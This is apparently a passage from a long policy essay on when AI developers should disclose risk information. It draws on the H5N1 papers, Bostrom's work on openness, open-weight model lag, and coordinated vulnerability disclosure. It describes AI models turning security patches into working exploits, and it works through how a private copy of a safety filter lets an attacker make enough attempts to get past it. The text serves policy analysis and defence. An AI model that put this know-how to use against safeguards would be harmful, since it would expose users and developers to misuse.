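| Item | Attacks caused | Attacks prevented | Other benefits | Earlier model: benefit and harm | Later model: benefit and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk score | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
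| Description of a threat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 and 1 | 33 and 10 |
| Step-by-step method | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 | 7 and 3 | 16 and 30 |

Regulators and customers can use the risk score to judge how worried to be, but it gives an attacker nothing to use. An attacker can get some ideas from the description of the threat, but it helps defenders more because they learn what to look for. Both become more valuable to publish as the model improves. Publishing the method lets other researchers check the developer's work, which is worth the risk with the earlier model. Publishing it becomes unsafe once an attack does more than 30 units of damage.

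Only one of the three items leaves the safe set, and the developer can still tell the public how dangerous the model is and in what way. The method would be safe again if a fix let defenders use it to prevent 0.3 attacks instead of 0.1, because its benefit with the later model would then be 36 against a harm of 30.

### Different kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom also concluded that the answer depends on the kind of information. He worried less about criminals than about rival developers who might build extremely advanced AI without adequate safeguards.

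Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. He was more worried about sharing source code and scientific methods, because that would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a year's lead, it can take that time and stay ahead, but if several rivals are a few weeks behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful.

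Bostrom had mixed views on disclosing what models can do. Disclosure might intensify the race, but it would also help governments and the public prepare. To prepare, they would need to know about developers' plans and their models' abilities, but not technical details. This is close to the division in the three-item example, although Bostrom was considering races rather than attacks.

Bostrom also considered whether a developer should be open at first and become secretive later. Early secrets matter less because they will probably have spread by the time AI becomes dangerous. But a developer that keeps the option of becoming secretive can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. When he wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work. Disclosure about training has since declined, which fits the pattern he described, but purely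 commercial motives could also explain the decline.

He called his analysis tentative, and most of it is reasoning about incentives with little data. It is a stronger argument for keeping some methods secret than for keeping risks secret.

### When one lab can publish for everyone

Several labs may hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can make it public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes publication too likely even if every lab has good intentions.

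Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each lab independently has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding the opposite. With *N* labs, the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten labs, it is about 65%. The most optimistic lab decides for everyone, and its error is likely to be larger when there are more labs.

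Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should be less willing to act alone. Labs could pool their evidence, defer to an existing institution or take a vote. If the five labs in the example published only when a majority agreed, wrongful publication would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and its probability would fall from 41% to less than 1%. When labs can't consult one another, each could demand a larger expected benefit before publishing.

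These figures assume that the labs' errors are independent, but labs read the same research and hire from the same places, so their errors are probably partly correlated. If they always made the same mistakes, five labs would be no more likely than one to publish wrongly, and a vote would not help.

The curse can also work against openness. Bostrom and colleagues applied it to any plan that one participant can spoil, such as a United Nations resolution that one permanent member can veto. If labs agreed to exchange safety information only when all of them took part, one overcautious lab could prevent a useful exchange.

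Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, makes this concession central to its case against conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answered the objection by arguing that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that institutions used to suppress dissent so heavily that some extra unilateral action did good. Neither side offers a systematic count of cases.

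For AI developers, the objection is more persuasive for some kinds of information than others. Ellsberg's documents showed the public what its government knew. An employee who revealed a bad test result would be doing something similar, but one who published a working attack method would not.

### How long secrecy lasts

The unilateralist's curse gets worse as the number of labs grows, and more labs reach any given level of capability over time. Some of them release their weights. Once an open-weight model matches the capabilities of a secretive developer's model, attackers can experiment directly on the open one, so the developer's secrecy offers much less protection.

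Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines results from many benchmarks, the average gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate of the lag was about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models could complete.

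The latest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo model 177 days behind. Raschka measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. The earlier four-month estimate used a different method, so the drop to three months may not be a real change.

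Public benchmark questions may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Training data that contained the public questions could explain the difference.

The lag also seems longer for hacking than for general ability. AISI estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in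 October for its successor, GLM-5.3. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of April 2026.

A few months of secrecy can be valuable if defenders use them. AISI described the lag as preparation time, during which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their defences. But if a dangerous detail becomes safe to publish once attackers could find it with an open-weight model, the developer has reason only to delay publishing it. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2011 that it might be impossible to keep military technology secrets more than about one generation ahead of an enemy.

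Model capability is an imperfect guide to how long a particular secret will last. A way around one company's safeguards could stay secret for years, since an open-weight model has different safeguards. An attacker with a capable model may also not think to look for a particular flaw until someone mentions it.

### When a hint is enough

The division between descriptions and methods assumes that most people can't turn one into the other. Stronger models weaken that assumption.

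In June 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on security patches. A patch fixes a flaw, but it also shows a skilled reader where the flaw was. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to require scarce experts, which gave users time to install the update. In the experiment, Claude Mythos Preview produced 8 working attacks from 18 patches for the Firefox browser, and another 8 from 21 patches for the core of Windows. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the researchers chose flaws that had become public after the models' training data ended. The slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours.

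The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes Anthropic as saying that "a lone operator" can now turn a month's patches into attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. By October, attackers no longer needed a restricted model for this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

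The experiments concern hints about software, so they are only indirect evidence about the hints in a system card, but they show how the three-item example could change. If a stronger model let less skilled people act on the description of the threat, the description might cause 0.4 attacks instead of 0.1. Its harm would then be 40, more than its benefit of 33, so it too would be unsafe to publish.

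A more capable model can make published hints easier to use, but it can also make them less necessary. Imagine 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 10 could discover a method alone and 50 could follow a published description. Publication helps the other 40. With a better model, perhaps 100 could discover the method alone and 400 could follow the description, so publication helps 300. With a still better model, 380 of those 400 might discover it alone, and publication would help only 20. The danger added by publishing a hint could therefore rise with capability and then fall, even as the total danger kept growing.

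Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called that overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Axios gives Papadatos some support, reporting that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, and that companies often have to test a patch or shut systems down before installing it.

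More secrecy would not solve this problem. Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, can keep the flaw secret until the patch is ready, but releasing the patch reveals it. Withholding the patch would leave everyone exposed. Software makers can do more by getting published fixes onto people's computers faster.

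## What biology's publication disputes show

If someone publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may need months or years to develop and distribute a new vaccine. They can't send out a patch as they can for software. That makes biology the hardest case for anyone who favours openness. It is also well documented, because scientists and governments have argued in public over several such papers.

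### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and for years scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily between people.

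Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each group altered the virus and tested it on ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Both produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

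The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over them. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and began designing a way for people with a legitimate need to see the removed details.

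Board members defended the recommendation in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and judged that full publication would do more harm than good. They also thought people needed to know that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals, so that governments could prepare.

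In February the WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They preferred full publication. Health officials could use the genetic details to look for similar changes in wild viruses, and the group thought this work was too urgent to wait for a restricted-access system.

The board met again in late March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority believed that neither revised paper gave enough information for near-term misuse, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also had new evidence that the details could help surveillance, and worried that withholding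 them would damage international cooperation.

The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the basic facts. They thought Fouchier's virus was about as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, and that someone could use his data immediately. They also doubted the benefits of publishing, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

One board member, Michael Imperiale, gave a more practical reason for the reversal. CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports him saying that nobody could find a way to share the details selectively, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. This cannot fully explain the reversal. In December the board had judged that full publication would do more harm than good, and on that judgment it should have chosen no publication. The majority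 must also have come to think that the details were less dangerous or more useful.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both included the kinds of detail the board had first wanted removed.

### Why redaction proved hard

The details would have been easy to remove but hard to get to the people who needed them, including health officials and laboratories in the countries where H5N1 was circulating. The participants in Geneva could not say who should qualify to receive them, which organisation should decide, or how to keep them confidential once many people had them. *The fight over flu*, a set of commentaries from the time, questioned whether one country should dominate the decision and asked whether the American board would also choose which foreign scientists could read the papers.

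In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the resulting research. A country that could not see the results of research on its samples might stop supplying them.

Export law also made it harder to legally send the redacted details to the few people meant to receive them. American and European rules limit the export of information that could help someone make weapons, but they exempt basic research that researchers share freely. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that Fouchier and Kawaoka lost this exemption when they agreed to redact their papers.

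Fouchier then needed a Dutch export licence to publish. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts that he at first resisted, although he risked up to six years in prison. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and his institution sued to overturn the requirement. A court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so it did not decide whether a government may require one for a scientific paper.

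Redaction also came late. Fouchier had described his result in Malta, and by March journal reviewers, the board and the WHO group had read one or both papers. The WHO group noted that both teams had used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the redacted details. Redaction would have protected mainly against people with less skill. If AI models can supply the missing details to them, redaction will protect less as the models improve.

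*Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing such details with those who needed them.

An AI developer can avoid some of these problems because it controls its test results and can decide what to remove before any outsider reads them. Some AI laws also expressly allow redaction. The developer would still have to decide which foreign researchers and governments may see the full version.

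### Three earlier cases

Scientists can also limit the research instead of the paper. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They agreed to hold off on some experiments and to carry out others under stricter containment. Their agreement became the starting point for federal guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing those guidelines in August 2026, after almost 50 years. Flu researchers also paused their transmissibility experiments in January 2012, and what they planned as a 60-day pause lasted a year.

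Reviewers can't always identify dangerous research in advance. In 2001, scientists working on pest control unexpectedly found a change to the mousepox virus that made vaccination ineffective in mice. The Congressional Research Service notes that this raised fears about the related smallpox virus. Reviewers of the original proposal would probably not have predicted the result.

In 2005, researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The biosecurity board supported publication, and the virus's genetic sequence has been public ever since. Publication can't be undone, but the technology for using the information keeps improving. A publication that was safe in 2005 could become more dangerous as laboratory work gets cheaper, or less dangerous as vaccines improve.

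### American policy since 2025

The United States now controls dangerous biological research mainly by deciding which experiments to fund. In May 2025 the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The order also gave officials 120 days to replace a 2024 policy on risky research, a deadline they missed by almost a year.

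The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dates from July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or seriously risks certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and that could do great harm to society. The listed outcomes include reconstructing an extinct pathogen, so a project like the 1918 reconstruction might not qualify for funding today. If research might fall under the ban, an independent government body must review it before the funding agency can approve it. The policy does not ban privately funded research, but institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report any that could be dangerous.

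The policy places no general restriction on publishing. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, describes it as "not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish" basic or applied research. But the policy treats information hazards as a possible source of harm, according to a summary by the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. A project's safety plan may also require researchers to alert journal publishers before they submit a paper. This addresses the board's 2012 objection to officials discovering a danger only when a manuscript is ready to print.

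The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", according to a passage quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The restrictions on dangerous experiments apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

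Federal agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. NIH kept suspended projects on hold until its own requirements were in place, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology criticized the limits on research, saying the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy leaves scientists much freer to publish than the board's first recommendation on H5N1 would have.

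### Withholding data from AI models

AI developers can withhold dangerous information from a model as well as from the public. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of organisms across the tree of life. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. By giving up this small part of the model's ability, they could be open about nearly everything else, and they published the weights, code and training data.

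The exclusion offers limited protection because the missing genomes are in public databases and anyone can train the published weights further on them. Other researchers have since done this and restored some of the missing ability. Exclusion would work better for unpublished data.

A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 focused on such data. It would sort biological data into "Biosecurity Data Levels", named after laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, with stricter controls on a small share, such as new measurements linking a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads. The people running such a system would need to settle questions that the WHO group could not, including who qualifies for access and who decides. But they could do so before the data circulated, without the pressure of an outbreak or a journal's deadline.

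Controls on materials can reduce the harm of published information without hiding any of it. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs DNA to build it, and companies that sell custom DNA can screen their customers and the sequences they order. The National Academies' workshop report *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes this screening as resting on voluntary guidance. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter asking lawmakers to make it mandatory. If screening worked well, more biological information would be safe to publish.

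### What system cards reveal about biological risk

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The card reported average scores of 25% for people without the models and 63% for those with Opus 4, but it did not include the plans.

More recent system cards state which danger thresholds a model has reached. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for help with new kinds of these weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

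Readers can weigh such a judgment only if they know how the developer reached it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, with 28 criteria in six categories. The criteria include how a test relates to a real threat, how the developer got the model to do its best, and how well human experts score on the same questions. Without this information, a score of 60% could mean that a model is better than most specialists or that the test was easy.

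*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact test conditions.

Real test questions and answers about weapons may be too dangerous to publish, but publishing a harmless sample question instead would avoid most of that risk. Knowing how many attempts a model was allowed, or how a human expert scored, seems less useful to an attacker. Since each developer had published something that another left out, they probably left out details more from habit than because the details were dangerous. Several developers also share more details with government AI institutes, so an outside expert may already have seen some of the facts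 missing from a card.

### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Written tests can't show whether a novice could carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a randomized trial of 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together represented the skills needed for dual-use work with viruses. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

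The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

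The main result is also imprecise because so few people finished. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a very low success rate. It does suggest that written tests overstate how much models helped novices in practice. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the best models of December 2026.

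For disclosure, the trial's design matters as much as its result. Hong and colleagues measured uplift directly and published the group sizes, outcomes and uncertainty, none of which reveals how to make a pathogen. Other researchers could repeat the trial with newer models and report it in the same way.

A trial that found a large uplift would be riskier to publish, because the news might encourage someone to try. But publishing it would also give governments a strong reason to require DNA screening and developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards.

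### Methods and warnings

In December 2011, every member of the H5N1 board voted to publish the finding that bird flu could become transmissible among mammals and to withhold the methods. Announcing the finding might have given someone the idea of making such a virus, but the board thought the warning would help the world prepare. The WHO group, which wanted to publish everything, agreed that the warning was valuable. The experts disagreed mainly about whether to publish the technical details.

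Some of those details might have to stay unpublished for decades. A working method for making a virus both deadly and highly contagious would stay dangerous until vaccines or other defences could stop the virus, and a better AI model might let more people follow the method. The board majority that voted to publish Fouchier's paper opposed adding such information to it. This is the best support from biology for the claim that some information becomes too dangerous to publish as capability rises.

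The H5N1 case doesn't establish the strong thesis, that the amount developers can safely disclose must shrink no matter what institutions exist. Both the majority and the minority on the board wanted a secure way to give sensitive details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. No system for this existed, but people could build one. An AI developer whose model devised a similarly dangerous method would have good reason to keep the method from the public, but the H5N1 case gives the developer little reason to hide that the model could devise it.

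## The security argument: whether secrecy protects models and software

A more capable model is worth more to a thief, and the abilities its safeguards hold back are more dangerous. Developers can therefore argue that describing how they protect a model, or where the protections fail, becomes riskier with each generation. Their models also find flaws in other people's software, so developers now know of thousands of flaws that criminals could exploit. But the people who run computer systems can often repair a flaw within weeks, which the biologists in the H5N1 dispute could not count on. Secrecy can give them time to do this, though it does little good if they don't use the time.

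### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies use the same equipment and manuals in many places, so an enemy will eventually get hold of them, but a key is short and quick to replace.

Modern encryption follows this rule. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, is public. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, so an attacker who knows the whole method still faces at least 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes in the method before people depend on it.

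Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing systems. It implies that a defence that would fail if someone described it is already weak against former employees, contractors and spies, who may know how it works. The principle doesn't imply that publishing a design makes it secure, or that someone who finds an unrepaired flaw should announce it at once.

### Weights and filters

A developer can largely protect its weights in the way Kerckhoffs recommended. It can encrypt them, keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, require two employees to approve any copy, and limit how fast data can leave its servers. It can describe these measures publicly without revealing the keys. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, 8 described their measures against model theft, though the index doesn't measure whether they work.

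A developer has better reasons to hide the names of the employees who can approve a copy, or a gap it hasn't closed yet. It also has more to lose than an army that uses a cipher, because the army can replace a stolen key but the developer can't get stolen weights back from a thief. As the model becomes more valuable, any help that a description gives thieves does more harm, but outside criticism of a weak defence is also more useful.

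Safeguards against misuse fit the principle less well. Many are models trained on examples to recognise dangerous requests or answers. Such a filter has no short key that the developer can hide while publishing everything else. Its security depends partly on attackers not knowing which inputs it misjudges, and the developer doesn't know all of them either.

Suppose that each attempt to get past a filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and that the developer suspends an account after 20 blocked attempts. Someone with one account has about a 2% chance of success. Someone with a private copy of the filter could make 5,000 attempts unobserved, with a 99% chance that at least one would work. The developer should therefore keep the filter and the details of its errors secret. It can still tell the public what the filter is for and how often it failed in testing. An attacker might use the failure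 rate to decide whether to attempt an attack, but couldn't learn from it which inputs to try.

### When disclosure helps security

Computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain when each slogan is right by rating, as high or low, how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The first slogan is right when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the second is right in the opposite case.

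One of Swire's variables, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy lasts longest when L is low, attackers try rarely and don't share what they learn, and the defender can change the defence between attacks. Software on general sale does badly on most of these counts, because attackers can test their own copies millions of times and compare results online.

A model that runs on its developer's servers is in between. Attackers can try often and share what they learn, but the developer can watch them and change the filter quickly. Secrecy about the filter therefore gives the developer a temporary advantage, which it has to keep renewing. An open-weight model is more like software sold to the public, since attackers can test it in private for as long as they like.

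Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguished keeping secrets for security from keeping them to beat competitors. A company can have both motives for the same secret, as Google may when it withholds details of its training data.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, the person who privately warns a software maker about a flaw usually also sets a date for telling the public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company will handle flaws that its models find, with new deadlines from January 2027:

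1. A human researcher confirms the flaw. Anthropic then reports it to the software's maintainers, the people who look after the code, and suggests a fix where it can.
2. If the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
3. The maintainers have 30 days to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw and 45 days for any other. They can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days.
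4. Anthropic tells the public about the flaw when a fix comes out or the time runs out, whichever happens first.
5. After a fix, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install it.

The deadline stops the secret from becoming permanent. Without it, a software maker could avoid the cost and embarrassment of fixing the flaw by doing nothing.

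### An example with a 30-day fix

Suppose that a flaw takes 30 days to fix, and that attackers would find it by themselves after 120 days. For simplicity, assume that everyone installs the fix at once. If *F* is the day of the fix, *P* the day of publication and *A* the day on which attackers would find the flaw alone, the number of days on which attackers can use it is

max(0, *F* − min(*P*, *A*))

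The danger begins when attackers learn of the flaw, whether by reading about it or finding it themselves, and ends when the flaw is fixed. The table covers one year. Its last column shows what happens if AI lets attackers find the flaw after only 10 days.

| Policy | Days of danger if attackers need 120 days | Days of danger if attackers need 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, fix on day 30 | 30 | 30 |
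| Warn the maker, publish after the fix on day 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Tell nobody, no fix | 245 | 355 |

Keeping silent about a flaw looks as safe as coordinated disclosure for the first 120 days, but after that it is by far the worst policy. Compared with immediate publication, warning the maker first spares users 30 days of danger when attackers are slow, but only 10 days when they are fast.

Better AI thus makes it less useful to keep a repairable flaw secret. This is nearly the opposite of the security argument that developers should say less about flaws as models improve.

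Users take time to install fixes. If they need 20 days, and attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, both policies that lead to a fix leave users in danger for another 20 days.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosing a software flaw raised the chance of the vendor releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. It used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others. A second data set gave consistent results. The study was observational, so other differences between disclosed and undisclosed flaws may explain some of the effect.

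Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days to fix each flaw, and sometimes a 14-day grace period. Schoen (2022) examined 346 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021 and that vendors then fixed, 294 of them within 90 days and another 34 in the grace period. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

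Schoen warned that the numbers were small and that the team's changing choice of targets could have affected them. The data also included no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. But Schoen suspected that vendors acted faster on Project Zero's reports than on other people's because they knew the team would publish.

### More flaws than people can repair

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and published running totals:

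| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that Anthropic uses "disclosed" here to mean reported to maintainers, not made public.

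The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of unpatched ones tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about 3. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This estimate is rough because Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix and some of its reports are false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company had just removed many duplicates from the November total.

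By November, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, most of which had not yet reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits its pace.

In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average can include only the flaws they had patched, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then, so it is weak evidence of how long the rest will take. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

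Companies did better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between organisations.

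More people to repair flaws would therefore help. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. If it works, maintainers will repair more flaws, and the people who find them can publish them sooner.

Wider sharing would help too. Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says lawmakers in Washington were worried at the time that restrictions on disclosure would hinder defenders. The partners were using the same model before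 and after the change, so its capability had not made the stricter rule necessary.

### Shorter deadlines

Google and Anthropic both responded to the surge in flaws by promising to publish sooner. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on November 13 that Google's Project Zero would cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. With few exceptions, the team will publish whether or not a fix exists. It also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a fix, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

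Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the cut from 90 days to 30 or 45. Its main reason was that a second model can increasingly find the same flaw as the first. Anthropic said it was seeing more of these rediscoveries but gave no rate. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, which makes the trend plausible.

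Software makers told Google that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared that vendors would fix the flaws Project Zero found before worse ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Google phased in the change partly for these reasons. Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that some of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still undisclosed after more than 90 days, three times the new limit.

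The formula from the earlier example shows when the objection is right. Suppose a fix takes 60 days whatever the deadline. If attackers would need 120 days to find the flaw on their own, publishing on day 30 exposes users to 30 days of danger they would otherwise avoid. If attackers would need only 20 days, users face 40 days of danger with or without the deadline. A shorter deadline makes users safer only if it leads to a faster fix or helps them protect themselves while they wait for one.

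Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and for flaws in the internet's technical standards. Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption could take longer still, because software makers can't patch them one by one.

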